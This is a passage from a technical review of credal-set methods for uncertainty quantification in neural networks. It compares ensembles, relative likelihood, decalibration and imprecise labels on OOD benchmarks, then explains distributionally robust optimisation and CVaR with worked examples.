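They timed two methods that build credal sets from ordinary five-member ensembles trained on CIFAR-10. Scoring the test images took 124 seconds with boxes and 308 seconds with hulls. Computing the predictions took only about two seconds, so most of the time went into measuring the sets, although they describe the overhead of the entropy calculation as marginal. For the highest entropy in a box, a routine that searches only for the common level c should be much faster.

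Very narrow intervals can make the optimisation even harder. In a test on corrupted images with a hundred classes, one credal method produced intervals about ten times narrower than another's. Wang and colleagues left out the results for the method with the narrower intervals because the entropy difference was too difficult to compute.

### Sets against distributions on the same predictions

Most published comparisons make it hard to tell whether credal sets help, because the credal and Bayesian methods also use different networks or training. In their comparative study, Wang and colleagues removed this difference by turning the same collection of predictions for each input into both a box and a uniform distribution over the predictions. They scored the boxes by entropy difference, generalised Hartley and maximum mean imprecision, and the uniform distributions by mutual information and two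 newer measures.

Label-wise variance is the variance of the members' probabilities for each class, summed over the classes. In the example, the variances are 0.007 for A, 0.016 for B and 0.009 for C, which gives 0.031. Abe and colleagues used the same quantity to measure disagreement within an ensemble.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far the predictions are from the single distribution that is closest to all of them:

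WD = ½ min over q of Σₘ Σₖ |pₘₖ − qₖ|

In the example, member 1's prediction is one of the closest distributions. Its total variation distance to each of the other two members is 0.2, so the sum is 0.4, or 0.13 per member. Dividing by the number of members doesn't change the ranking of inputs.

The predictions came from six model families: deep ensembles of five networks, three kinds of ensemble that need less compute and have four members each, and two approximate Bayesian methods with ten predictions per input. Wang and colleagues trained each family ten times per setting and tested it on 14 benchmarks, six for selective classification and eight for OOD detection. The AUROCs below are for OOD detection, in per cent, averaged over families and runs.

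| Training data and OOD inputs | Entropy difference | Generalised Hartley | Maximum mean imprecision | Mutual information | Label-wise variance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 78.0 | 83.0 | 80.4 | 76.6 | 76.9 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10, clothing | 87.4 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 86.4 | 84.7 | 87.3 |
| Ships, ships from other datasets | 85.2 | 88.6 | 87.7 | 86.9 | 86.6 | 88.2 |
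| Ships, corrupted images of ships | 79.3 | 85.6 | 84.6 | 82.5 | 83.0 | 85.1 |
| Clothing, house numbers | 92.2 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 | 93.2 |
| Clothing, CIFAR-10 | 93.1 | 91.7 | 90.9 | 90.7 | 89.4 | 91.3 |
| House numbers, clothing | 96.5 | 97.4 | 96.7 | 97.0 | 95.7 | 97.0 |
| House numbers, CIFAR-10 | 96.5 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 97.7 | 96.3 | 97.7 |

The box with generalised Hartley has the highest average in seven of the eight rows, but in selective classification the uniform distribution with the Wasserstein distance did best on all six benchmarks, according to significance tests over the ten runs. The margins were tiny. On a benchmark of tissue images from scanners absent from the training data, the average area under the accuracy-rejection curve was 0.9683 for the Wasserstein distance and 0.9680 for generalised Hartley. The Wasserstein distance significantly beat every other measure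 in all six families, so its advantage is consistent but of little practical use.

The choice of measure mattered more than the choice between set and distribution. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the scores of different measures differed by about five points within each representation, while the best measure for sets beat the best for distributions by only 1.3 points. The entropy difference came last on every selective classification benchmark, and in OOD detection it did better than mutual information in four rows and worse in the other four. So a study that scores credal sets by entropy difference and ordinary ensembles by mutual information, as Wang and colleagues do for shift-trained ensembles, compares two measures as well as two kinds of predictor.

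Wang and colleagues suggest that generalised Hartley does well because it takes the structure of the whole set into account, and the Wasserstein distance because it directly measures how spread out the predictions are. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't test them. The explanations also don't account for the one row in which the entropy difference beats every other measure, for networks trained on images of clothing and shown CIFAR-10 images.

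The model family can matter far more than any of this. With the generalised Hartley measure, the average AUROC on corrupted ships was 73.0% for one of the Bayesian methods and 90.8% for one of the ensembles that need less compute.

The results cover only box credal sets, so they don't show how hulls would compare. No dataset had more than ten classes, and generalised Hartley is impractical for datasets with hundreds. The study doesn't test average interval width as a separate measure, although it takes the least computation when there are many classes. It also leaves out Prior Networks and similar methods, because Wang and colleagues found no general way to build those methods' output from the same predictions. In *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Chau and colleagues (2026) propose new measures based on distances and describe the problem as underexplored for more than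 two classes.

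## Credal predictors that do not model shift

Most current credal predictors judge what is plausible from the training data alone and assume nothing about how test data may differ. Wang and colleagues, who train ensemble members for different degrees of shift, argue that three leading methods (the credal wrapper, credal ensembling and relative likelihood) capture only the disagreement caused by random initialisation. Whether this criticism is fair depends on what determines the width of each method's credal sets.

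### Sets from an ordinary ensemble

The credal wrapper, which Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs no training beyond that of a deep ensemble. It turns the members' predictions into a box credal set, predicts with the intersection probability and uses the entropy difference as its epistemic score. The width of the box reflects whatever made the members differ, which in a standard deep ensemble is training randomness. The only extra computation is finding the highest and lowest entropy.

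Nguyen and colleagues' credal ensembling, from the same year, also starts from an ordinary ensemble but can leave out members whose predictions are too far from the rest. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *probly*, a paper on the software library of that name. For each input, the procedure finds the distribution with the smallest average squared distance to the members' predictions. With Euclidean distance, this is the average of the predictions. The procedure then sorts the members by their distance from this distribution, drops the furthest fraction α and takes the hull of the remaining predictions.

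In the earlier three-member example, the distances from the average are 0.12 for member 1, 0.21 for member 2 and 0.19 for member 3. With α = 1/3, member 2 drops out, although it is hardly further away than member 3, and the interval for B shrinks from [0.1, 0.4] to [0.1, 0.2]. Trimming makes more sense when 99 networks agree and one badly trained network doesn't, since α = 0.01 then removes the outlier. But a member may also disagree for a good reason, and its distance from the average doesn't reveal why it disagrees. Hofman and colleagues set α = 0 in their benchmark, citing earlier work in which this gave the best results. Nothing is then trimmed, so credal ensembling is just the hull of a deep ensemble.

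### Models that fit nearly as well as the best

*Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* starts from a definition of plausibility that doesn't mention random seeds. The likelihood L(h) of a model h is the product of the probabilities it gives to the observed training labels. Its relative likelihood is

γ(h) = L(h) / (highest likelihood of any model in the class)

A model is plausible at level α if γ(h) ≥ α. The credal set for a new input comes from the predictions of all plausible models. In Moral's graded sets, nearly the same ratio serves as a degree of possibility, without a cut-off.

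Suppose a coin lands heads in 7 of 10 tosses, and let θ be its chance of heads. The likelihood is θ⁷(1 − θ)³, which is highest at θ = 0.7. With α = 0.5, the plausible values of θ satisfy

(θ/0.7)⁷ × ((1 − θ)/0.3)³ ≥ 0.5

The left side equals 0.5 at θ = 0.517 and at θ = 0.848, so the credal set for the next toss gives heads a probability between 0.52 and 0.85. A fair coin has a relative likelihood of 0.44, so it falls just outside the set. Raising α to 0.8 narrows the interval to [0.60, 0.79], and α = 1 leaves only 0.7.

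This calculation involves no randomness once the tosses are known. The interval is wide because there are only ten tosses. With 70 heads in 100 tosses and α = 0.5, it shrinks to [0.64, 0.75], about a third of its former width. The width reflects data uncertainty, one of the five sources.

For a neural network, nobody can list all plausible models, so the method searches for some of them. It trains one network as fully as possible as the best fit. It then sets a series of thresholds between α and 1 and trains another network for each, stopping when the network's relative likelihood reaches its threshold. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, who use the method to test their distance-based measures, take the hull of the resulting predictions, while Hofman and colleagues take the box. Because some networks stop early, training takes slightly less computation than for a deep ensemble of the same size.

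Networks that fit the same data equally well may still be too much alike, so the method uses an initialisation called ToBias to make each one favour a different class at the start. Member m starts with a bias of 100 on the raw score for class m, so it initially assigns nearly all the probability to that class for every input. Training has to remove the effect of this bias wherever it contradicts the training data. On inputs unlike the training data, some of the effect may remain, and the members' predictions would then differ. This difference between members is deliberate, unlike the random initial weights of a deep ensemble.

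### Shifting the outputs of one network

Training ten networks is impractical for many large models. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) keeps the likelihood criterion but applies it to a single trained network. Decalibration moves the network's outputs away from the best fit, as far as the criterion allows. It is the reverse of calibration, which adjusts the outputs to make the network's probabilities more accurate.

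The procedure treats one class at a time. It adds the same number t to the raw score for class k on every input, which changes the class's probability from pₖ to

pₖeᵗ / (pₖeᵗ + 1 − pₖ)

It then looks for the smallest and largest t at which the likelihood on the training data is still at least α times that of the unshifted network. The log-likelihood is a concave function of t, so the permitted values form an interval, and repeated halving finds its ends. These two values of t give the lower and upper probability of class k for any new input, and the probability intervals for all the classes define a box. Shifting all the scores at once would explore more alternatives, but finding the lower bounds would then be a non-convex problem with possibly many solutions, so Hofman and colleagues shift the score of one class at a time.

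Suppose a two-class network is trained on ten scans that it cannot tell apart, seven of them healthy, and so predicts "healthy" with probability 0.7 for each. With α = 0.5, t can range from −0.78 to 0.87, which gives the same interval as in the coin example, [0.52, 0.85]. For a new scan with a predicted probability of 0.9, the interval is [0.80, 0.96], and for one with a predicted probability of 0.5, it is [0.31, 0.70].

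The permitted range of t is the same for every input, so the interval for a class depends only on the network's original probability for that class. Two inputs with the same probability vector therefore always get the same credal set, even if one is a familiar but ambiguous image and the other is unlike anything in the training data. The set still reflects how tightly the training data constrain the overall level of each class's scores.

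The method needs only raw scores and labelled examples, with no retraining and no access to the network's weights. Hofman and colleagues could therefore apply it to TabPFN, a model for tabular data that learns from examples given in its input. They used the epistemic scores (with α = 0.8) to choose which further examples to give TabPFN, and this improved its predictions more than choosing at random. They also applied the method to CLIP, which classifies images by comparing them with short text descriptions. CLIP misclassified a photograph of a ship out of the water in a dock, but the credal set's probability intervals were high for ship, truck and car, so the set still included the correct answer as a possibility.

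### Several priors

*Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* derives its credal sets from differences between priors. The version that Hofman and colleagues implement for probly trains ten Bayesian networks, each with its own normal prior over the weights. On CIFAR-10, the priors' standard deviations range from 0.1 to 3.0. For a new input, the method averages 20 sampled predictions from each network and takes the hull of the ten averages. It then chooses the class with the highest lower probability.

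The table uses the coin example again to show what the interval width measures. It compares the relative-likelihood intervals at α = 0.5 with the intervals from the earlier set of priors, each of which counts as much as two tosses.

| Tosses | Relative likelihood of at least 0.5 | Priors worth two tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.52 to 0.85 | 0.58 to 0.75 |
| 70 heads in 100 | 0.64 to 0.75 | 0.69 to 0.71 |

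With ten times the data, the relative-likelihood interval becomes about three times narrower and the interval from the priors more than eight times narrower. The relative-likelihood interval reflects how far the observed share of heads could be off by chance, which shrinks with the square root of the number of tosses. The interval from the priors reflects only how much two imaginary tosses still influence the result. Each posterior also contains uncertainty from the limited data, but averaging over the posterior removes that uncertainty before the set is formed.

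The width also depends on which priors the developers include. Hofman and colleagues had to pick the ten standard deviations themselves, because the original paper lists no settings for the priors and its code repository is empty.

### Imprecise labels

In the methods above, every training example has one label. Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, let the labels be credal sets. Suppose ten people label a photograph, and seven choose cat, two choose dog and one chooses fox. The training label would usually be either the majority class, cat, or the vote shares (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Wang and Chau use only the top class's share, as a lower bound on that class's probability. The credal label contains every distribution that gives cat a probability of at least 0.7, however the rest is divided between dog and fox.

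Their classifier is one network with two output heads. For each training image, the pessimistic head minimises its loss under the least favourable distribution in the credal label, and the optimistic head minimises its loss under the most favourable. Both distributions are easy to find with the cross-entropy loss. The pessimistic head's distribution puts the free 0.3 on the class to which that head gives the lowest probability, and the optimistic head's distribution puts it on the class to which that head gives the highest. The credal set for a new input is the line segment between the two heads' predictions, and its score is the total variation distance between those predictions. Training takes little more computation than training one ordinary network.

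If both heads learned this photograph perfectly, the pessimistic one would predict (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) and the optimistic one (1, 0, 0). The distance between them is 0.3, the share of votes that did not go to cat. The final prediction is their average, which gives cat 0.85, well above the annotators' 0.7.

The width therefore comes from the labels and would remain even if all training runs gave identical results. It is less clear whether this width is epistemic, because a thousand people voting in the same proportions would produce an equally wide credal label, although the true vote shares would be known much more precisely. Wang and Chau mean the set to represent doubt about which label distribution is right, but a set built this way also includes ordinary ambiguity, which is aleatoric. When every image has one certain label, the two heads have the same target, so their disagreement can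 only come from training.

Wang and Chau tested the method using labels from human annotators, another network's predictions as labels, and label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount. They report that, overall, it balances accuracy, calibration and selective classification well compared with competing methods. They also prove a bound on the expected loss of the average prediction, with a penalty that grows with the imprecision of the labels. The proof assumes that each credal label contains the true distribution.

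### The methods on one benchmark

The probly benchmark compares these methods, apart from Wang and Chau's, under the same conditions. Several of its authors also developed relative likelihood and decalibration, so they had no obvious reason to favour the credal wrapper. The benchmark uses small residual networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and larger, pretrained ones fine-tuned on ImageNet, with ten members per ensemble and three runs per method. For CIFAR-10, the near OOD inputs came from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with other classes, and the far ones were digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the near inputs were objects outside its thousand classes, and the far ones were textures and photographs of plants and animals. The table gives the average AUROC in per cent.

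| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 87.2 | 91.2 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.1 | 92.8 | 78.3 | 82.0 |
| Credal wrapper | 91.8 | 95.2 | 80.0 | 82.8 |
| Credal ensembling (α = 0) | 91.8 | 95.1 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Relative likelihood (α = 1) | 91.7 | 95.1 | 80.6 | 82.7 |
| Credal Bayesian | 87.2 | 89.8 | 80.0 | 82.3 |
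| Interval network (*CreINNs*) | 75.3 | 81.2 | 75.4 | 75.5 |
| Decalibration (α = 0.5) | 61.6 | 60.0 | 64.4 | 67.8 |

The credal wrapper used the same trained networks as the deep ensemble and beat it in all four columns. Its gain of 0.8 to 2.4 points must therefore come from summarizing the predictions with a box and using the entropy difference instead of mutual information. Such a gain may not carry over to other data. In the earlier comparison on 14 benchmarks, the entropy difference beat mutual information in only half of the OOD tests. Hofman and colleagues found a much larger effect from another change of measure. When they scored the deep ensemble by how far its members disagree about the most likely class, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 images fell from 90.1% to 79.9%, because that score is zero whenever all members rank the same class first.

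With α = 0, credal ensembling differs from the wrapper mainly in using the hull instead of the box, and the results are almost identical. The box's extra distributions therefore hardly matter for OOD detection here. Relative likelihood also matches the wrapper, except on near ImageNet inputs, where it leads by 0.6 points, which is more than the variation between runs.

The credal Bayesian method clearly improved on a single Bayesian network, which reached only 82.8% and 83.5% on the two CIFAR-10 tests and 74.8% and 77.8% on ImageNet. Using several priors therefore worked better than using one. On CIFAR-10 the method was still no better than one ordinary network, but other priors might change that.

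Decalibration did far worse than the single network it starts from. This is hard to reconcile with the decalibration paper, which reports that ensemble-based methods were only slightly better than decalibration at OOD detection after training on CIFAR-10. A likely reason is that its intervals were combined with the entropy difference. In the example with scans, the entropy difference is only 0.12 bits for the undecided prediction of 0.5 but 0.45 bits for the fairly confident prediction of 0.9, because entropy changes faster near certainty. If networks tend to be less certain about foreign inputs, many foreign inputs can therefore score lower than familiar ones.

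The main argument for decalibration is that it takes less compute than an ensemble. A single CIFAR-10 network took about half an hour to train and an ensemble about five hours. On ImageNet the times were about 3 and 25 hours. Deep deterministic uncertainty also trains only one network, and it measures how unusual an input's internal features are. It reached 89.9% and 93.5% on CIFAR-10 but did poorly on near ImageNet inputs, at 68.1%. Unlike decalibration, it needs access to the network's internal features.

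In selective classification, the methods' scores were closer together. On ImageNet, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve was 0.927 for a single network, 0.930 for the credal wrapper and 0.935 for the deep ensemble, so the wrapper did slightly worse than the ensemble with the same networks. Decalibration was again last among the credal methods, at 0.860. Hofman and colleagues conclude that how the ensemble is built matters more for this task than the choice between sets and distributions.

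Their third test was active learning, where a useful epistemic score should identify examples that the model can learn from. On artificial tabular data with five classes, accuracy averaged over the rounds was 87.5% for an ordinary network given random examples, 83.7% for the credal wrapper with examples selected by epistemic uncertainty, and 48.0% for relative likelihood. On CIFAR-10 the wrapper reached 83.7%, against 79.4% for the ordinary network with random examples. Most of that gain came from the ensemble's better predictions, since ensembles with random examples already matched an ordinary network trained on well-chosen ones. High epistemic scores did not reliably mark the examples most worth labelling, though Hofman and colleagues suspect the problem lies in the estimates rather than the idea.

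### Only training randomness?

Wang and colleagues' criticism is correct for the credal wrapper, whose sets contain no information beyond the deep ensemble's predictions. The same is true of credal ensembling. On ImageNet, the benchmark's ensemble members share their pretrained weights, so they differ only through the randomness of fine-tuning. How much the members share can matter a great deal. In a kind of ensemble that needs less compute, ten members shared all layers except the last, and their disagreement detected far OOD inputs on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 49.8%, no better than guessing.

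The criticism applies least to decalibration, and Wang and colleagues don't direct it at that method. Decalibration uses a single network and derives its intervals from the likelihood of the training data, with no random step. The intervals narrow as data accumulate, as the coin's do, so they reflect data uncertainty. But they reflect only a very small part of it, the uncertainty about one shift per class that is the same for all inputs. The benchmark shows that a method without training randomness doesn't necessarily produce a useful score.

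Relative likelihood is in between. Its definition admits models that limited data can't rule out, and ToBias adds differences that are not random. But the benchmark used α = 1, again because earlier results favoured it. At that setting, all networks train until they fit as well as the best one, which removes the tolerance for slightly worse models that produced the whole interval in the coin example. The set still has some width, because networks that fit the training data equally well can make different predictions elsewhere. These differences come from the networks' starting points, partly from random weights and partly from ToBias. It is unclear how much ToBias contributes. On ImageNet, where relative likelihood had its small lead, only ten of the thousand classes could have a member biased towards them.

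The definition of a plausible model can include networks that the search does not find. In the earlier example where all the cancerous lesions and none of the harmless ones have ink marks, a network that relies on the ink and one that relies on the lesion are both plausible at any α. The full set of plausible models would therefore give a very wide interval for an unmarked cancerous lesion. An ensemble gives such an interval only if training finds both kinds of network. All ten networks are trained to minimise the average loss on the same photographs, so if ink is the easier cue to learn, they may all rely on it. Different starting points could lead some networks to rely on the lesion instead, but the training does not favour networks that do well on photographs where the ink is missing.

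## Distributionally robust optimisation

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the training data, so relying on a misleading cue adds little to the loss if the cue fails on only a few examples. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the worst average loss over a set of distributions near the training distribution, so the network has to perform reasonably well even if the difficult cases become more common.

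### From one distribution to a set

For a network with weights θ and losses ℓₙ(θ) on N training examples, ERM solves

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σₙ ℓₙ(θ)

DRO replaces the training distribution by a set U and solves

minimise over θ: max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(θ)]

where E_Q[ℓ(θ)] is the expected loss if examples come from Q. If U contains only the training distribution, DRO and ERM are the same.

DRO applies the maximin rule for credal sets to the choice of network, selecting the one with the lowest worst-case expected loss over U. U contains distributions over input-label pairs, not just over labels like the credal sets that credal predictors output. A network trained with DRO still outputs a single probability vector.

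Fröhlich and Williamson (2022), in *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities*, describe the uncertainty in DRO as "hallucinated ambiguity". In Ellsberg's problem, the person betting doesn't know how many marbles are blue, whereas developers using DRO know the distribution of their training data exactly and add other distributions because they doubt that it matches the true one. They doubt this because the training set is a finite sample and because conditions may change after training. Both are sources of epistemic uncertainty, and the optimisation doesn't distinguish between them.

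In practice, DRO often works by reweighting the training examples:

minimise over θ: max over w in W of (1/N) Σₙ wₙ ℓₙ(θ)

Here W is the set of permitted weights. The optimisation is usually described as a game between a learner, which adjusts the network, and an adversary, which is the inner maximisation over the weights. Each round computes the losses, finds the permitted weights that maximise their weighted average, and then changes the network to lower that average. Wang and colleagues call W a subjective design choice, since nobody knows the test distribution in advance.

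### Choosing the set

Suppose a network has losses of 2.0, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 on eight training examples. The ordinary average is 0.625. The worst-case weighted average depends on which weights the developers allow.

One option is a divergence ball, which contains all distributions within a given divergence of the training distribution. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study the χ² divergence, which for a set of weights is

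D(w) = (1/2N) Σₙ (wₙ − 1)²

If the limit on D is ρ, the worst average is the ordinary average plus √(2ρ) times the standard deviation of the losses, provided that none of the weights needed to reach it are negative. The standard deviation in the example is 0.634, so ρ = 0.5 gives a worst average of 1.26. The hardest example then has a weight of 3.2.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, warn that divergence balls can make a model too pessimistic, because it prepares for implausible distributions. They use group DRO, in which developers divide the training data into groups, for example by hospital. The set then contains every mixture of the groups. It is a hull, like the hull of an ensemble's predictions, but its corners are the groups' distributions. The average loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses,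 so it cannot exceed the highest of them:

worst average = max over groups g of (average loss in g)

If the losses 2.0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 come from one hospital and the other four come from a second, the hospitals' average losses are 0.7 and 0.55, and group DRO minimises the larger average, 0.7. Developers have to know which group each training example belongs to, but not the groups of the test examples.

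A third option is to put the same upper limit on every example's weight. It requires no groups, and it leads to conditional value at risk.

### Conditional value at risk

For a level δ between 0 and 1, the permitted weights satisfy

wₙ ≥ 0, Σₙ wₙ = N and wₙ ≤ 1/δ

Moving weight from one example to another with a higher loss raises the weighted average. The maximum therefore gives the highest-loss examples as much weight as the limit allows. Each can take 1/δ and the total is N, so δN examples reach the limit and the others get zero. The worst average is then

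CVaR = (1/(δN)) × (sum of the δN largest losses)

This is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level δ, the average loss over the worst fraction δ of the examples.

| δ | Highest permitted weight | Examples with positive weight | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | All eight | 5.0/8 = 0.625 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | The worst six | 4.8/6 = 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | The worst four | 4.4/4 = 1.1 |

When δ = 1, every weight must be 1, and DRO becomes ERM. Lowering δ allows more sets of weights without ruling any out, so CVaR never falls.

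The level δ can change which network training selects. Suppose a second network has a loss of 0.7 on each of the eight examples. ERM selects the first network, whose average loss is 0.625. At δ = 0.875, CVaR averages the seven largest losses, which gives 4.9/7 = 0.7 for the first network, the same as for the second. At any lower δ, the second network has the lower CVaR.

If δN isn't a whole number, one example gets the remaining weight. At δ = 0.6 the weight limit is 1.67. The worst four examples have this weight, the fifth has a weight of 1.33, and CVaR is 0.95. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) defines CVaR as the mean of the losses above a quantile. That definition gives 1.1 here, because only four losses are above the 40% quantile of 0.2. The two definitions agree for continuous losses, and with thousands of examples the difference is usually tiny.

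Levy and colleagues also use an equivalent formula with a cut-off η:

CVaR = min over η of [η + (1/(δN)) Σₙ max(ℓₙ − η, 0)]

At δ = 0.5, a cut-off of 0.4 is one of the best values. Three losses exceed it, by 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4, so CVaR is 0.4 + 2.8/4 = 1.1. This formula requires no sorting, because training can adjust η along with the network's weights.

### A credal set over the training examples

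Dividing the weights by N turns them into probabilities qₙ, which sum to 1 and lie between 0 and 1/(δN). The permitted weights therefore form a box credal set over training examples instead of classes. With 20 training examples and δ = 0.5, this is the same set as the earlier box with 20 classes, each with a probability from 0 to 0.1. With eight examples, still at δ = 0.5, the set has 70 extreme points, each giving a probability of 1/4 to four examples. The adversary chooses the extreme point for the four examples with the highest losses, which it can find by sorting.

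In the theory of imprecise probability, this set is known as the pari-mutuel model, after a form of betting. Pelessoni, Vicig and Zaffalon (2009), in *The Pari-Mutuel Model*, explain its origin. The fair price of a bet that pays 1 if A happens is P(A). A bookmaker who wants a profit multiplies this price by a constant greater than 1, which corresponds to 1/δ in CVaR. Walley treated the higher price as an upper probability and capped it at 1, since anyone who paid more than 1 would be certain to lose:

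upper P(A) = min(P(A)/δ, 1)

lower P(A) = max((P(A) − (1 − δ))/δ, 0)

Montes, Miranda and Destercke, in *Pari-Mutuel Probabilities as an Uncertainty Model*, prove that a distribution satisfies these bounds for every event if and only if it satisfies the upper bound for each single outcome. When the outcomes are N equally probable training examples, this bound is 1/(δN), exactly the limit in CVaR. (Their δ has a different meaning. They write the multiplier as 1 + δ.)

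Pelessoni and colleagues also show that extending Walley's upper probabilities from events to losses gives CVaR, which they call tail value at risk. They use what Walley calls the natural extension, which adds no assumptions beyond the upper probabilities. Their formula is the one with the cut-off η, with η set to a quantile of the losses.

The connection goes beyond CVaR to the coherent risk measures used in finance, which assign a number to an uncertain loss under a few consistency conditions. For example, the risk of two losses together must not exceed the sum of their separate risks. According to *Measuring Model Risk* (2013), every coherent risk measure is the worst expected loss over some closed convex set of probabilities. Fröhlich and Williamson start from the equivalence between these measures and Walley's upper expectations, and remark that the connection has received little attention.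 In DRO, choosing a risk measure therefore also means choosing a credal set, and the set shows more clearly which shifts the developers have allowed for.

### What δ = 0.5 covers

At δ = 0.5, a subgroup's share of the data can at most double. The formula for lower probability gives its smallest possible share. A subgroup that makes up 10% of the training data can have any share from 0% to 20%, and one that makes up 60% can have any share from 20% to 100%.

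The set includes a population made up entirely of one subgroup if that subgroup's original share is at least δ. CVaR is therefore at least as high as the average training loss of every such subgroup. In the example with two hospitals, each hospital contributes half the data, and both average losses are below the CVaR of 1.1. The bound also covers subgroups that developers have not identified, which is an advantage over group DRO.

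Small subgroups get much less protection. Waterbirds, one of the datasets that Sagawa and colleagues use, combines photographs of birds with backgrounds of land or water. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images, about 1.2%, show waterbirds on land. At δ = 0.5, their share can rise to at most 2.3%. Covering a test set of only such images would require a δ of about 0.012, which leaves one or two examples in a batch of 128.

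Wang and colleagues train networks at several levels of δ, but don't go below 0.5. They point out that δ = 0.3 would use only 38 examples from a batch of 128, and that such small subsets can cause large, unstable updates, especially early in training. The small values of δ that would protect rare groups may therefore be impractical for deep networks.

A kind of input absent from the training data gets no weight at any δ, because its share is zero and multiplying by 1/δ leaves it at zero. The set therefore excludes scans from an unfamiliar type of scanner. The χ² ball has the same limitation because its distributions also only reweight the training data. Some DRO methods use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples would have to move to turn one distribution into another. Their sets can include altered inputs, but developers must then decide which alterations count as small.

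The same problem arises with the ink marks on photographs of skin lesions. If the ink matches the diagnosis in every training photograph, no reweighting can show that it is unreliable. But if a few cancerous lesions have no ink, a network that relies on ink will have high losses on them, and DRO can increase their weight.

The straight line fitted to y = x² shows how little reweighting can change predictions outside the training range. The errors are symmetrical about the middle of the range, so minimising the CVaR of the squared error gives a slope of 1 at every δ. Only the height of the line changes, and its prediction at x = 2 is

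11/6 + (1 − δ)³/24

ERM predicts 1.833, δ = 0.5 gives 1.839, and the limit as δ approaches zero is 1.875. The true value is 4.

At δ = 0.5 the set contains the training distribution restricted to the upper half of the range, and the best line for that distribution predicts 2.46 at x = 2. DRO doesn't return this line, because it fits one compromise line to limit the worst loss over the whole set. Including a distribution in the set is therefore different from training a network for it.

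### Finding the worst examples in each batch

Networks usually train on small random batches, and calculating the losses on the whole dataset before every update would take a lot of compute. CVaR training therefore often selects the fraction δ of each batch with the highest losses. On average, this underestimates the true CVaR.

Suppose δ = 0.5 and the eight examples form two batches of four. If one batch contains the four highest losses, its worst two average 1.6 and the other batch's worst two average 0.2, so the estimate is 0.9 instead of 1.1. No split can give more than 1.1, because the four selected examples cannot have a higher average than the worst four. The average over all possible batches of four is 1.06. With a batch size of one, the only example in each batch is always selected, so DRO becomes ERM.

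Levy and colleagues prove that the expected estimate is never too high, and that the error is at most a constant times

B/√(δn)

where B is the range of the losses and n the batch size. Halving this bound requires a batch four times as large. In general the bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor, though the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n if the losses have no large gaps between them.

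The error was much less of a problem in their experiments, which trained linear models on images of digits and on ImageNet. It was already negligible with batches of ten. Their batch methods needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient computations than methods that use the whole dataset for each update. They also tested an estimator that largely avoids the error, but its estimates varied more, and it worked less well than ordinary batches of a suitable size. Their guarantees that training finds a nearly optimal model assume a convex loss, which deep networks don't have. For deep networks, the batch error is probably minor at moderate δ, but the evidence is indirect.

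### When the network fits all the training data

Reweighting has an effect only while some examples have higher losses than others. If a network has zero loss on every training example, its average loss is zero under any weights, so it is optimal for both ERM and DRO. Large networks can come close to zero loss on every training example.

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three tasks. In Waterbirds, the background is a misleading cue for the type of bird. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, gender is a misleading cue for hair colour. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. In MultiNLI, the network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading cue for contradiction. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

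| Dataset | Regularisation | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong weight penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong weight penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

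With standard regularisation, both ERM and DRO classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly even in the worst group, and DRO gave almost no benefit on CelebA and MultiNLI. With strong regularisation, the networks could no longer fit all the training data. ERM fitted the common groups well and the rare ones poorly, while DRO kept training accuracy high on the rare groups. With early stopping, DRO lowered average test accuracy by about one to three percentage points.

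Strong regularisation often made ERM much worse, so comparing ERM and DRO under the same regularisation overstates DRO's benefit. With each method at its best setting, DRO still leads by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI.

The Waterbirds result with standard regularisation doesn't fit the explanation well, because DRO was 17 points better even though both networks classified all the training images correctly. A correct answer can still have a small positive loss, so the weights may have affected how training reached its solution. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that DRO brings no improvement once the training loss is almost zero, but their results support this for only two of the three datasets.

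Even with strong regularisation, a model can be much less accurate on test data than on training data for small groups. On Waterbirds, DRO with a strong weight penalty had a gap of 15.4 points between training and test accuracy for the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n to each group's training loss before choosing the worst group, where n is the size of the group and C is a constant set by the developers. The amount added for a group of 100 examples is ten times the amount added for a group of 10,000.

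The argument about zero loss also applies to CVaR. The large improvements may not carry over, because Sagawa and colleagues knew the relevant groups and their method could give a rare group all the weight, whereas CVaR at δ = 0.5 can at most double that group's share.

### Mislabelled and ambiguous examples

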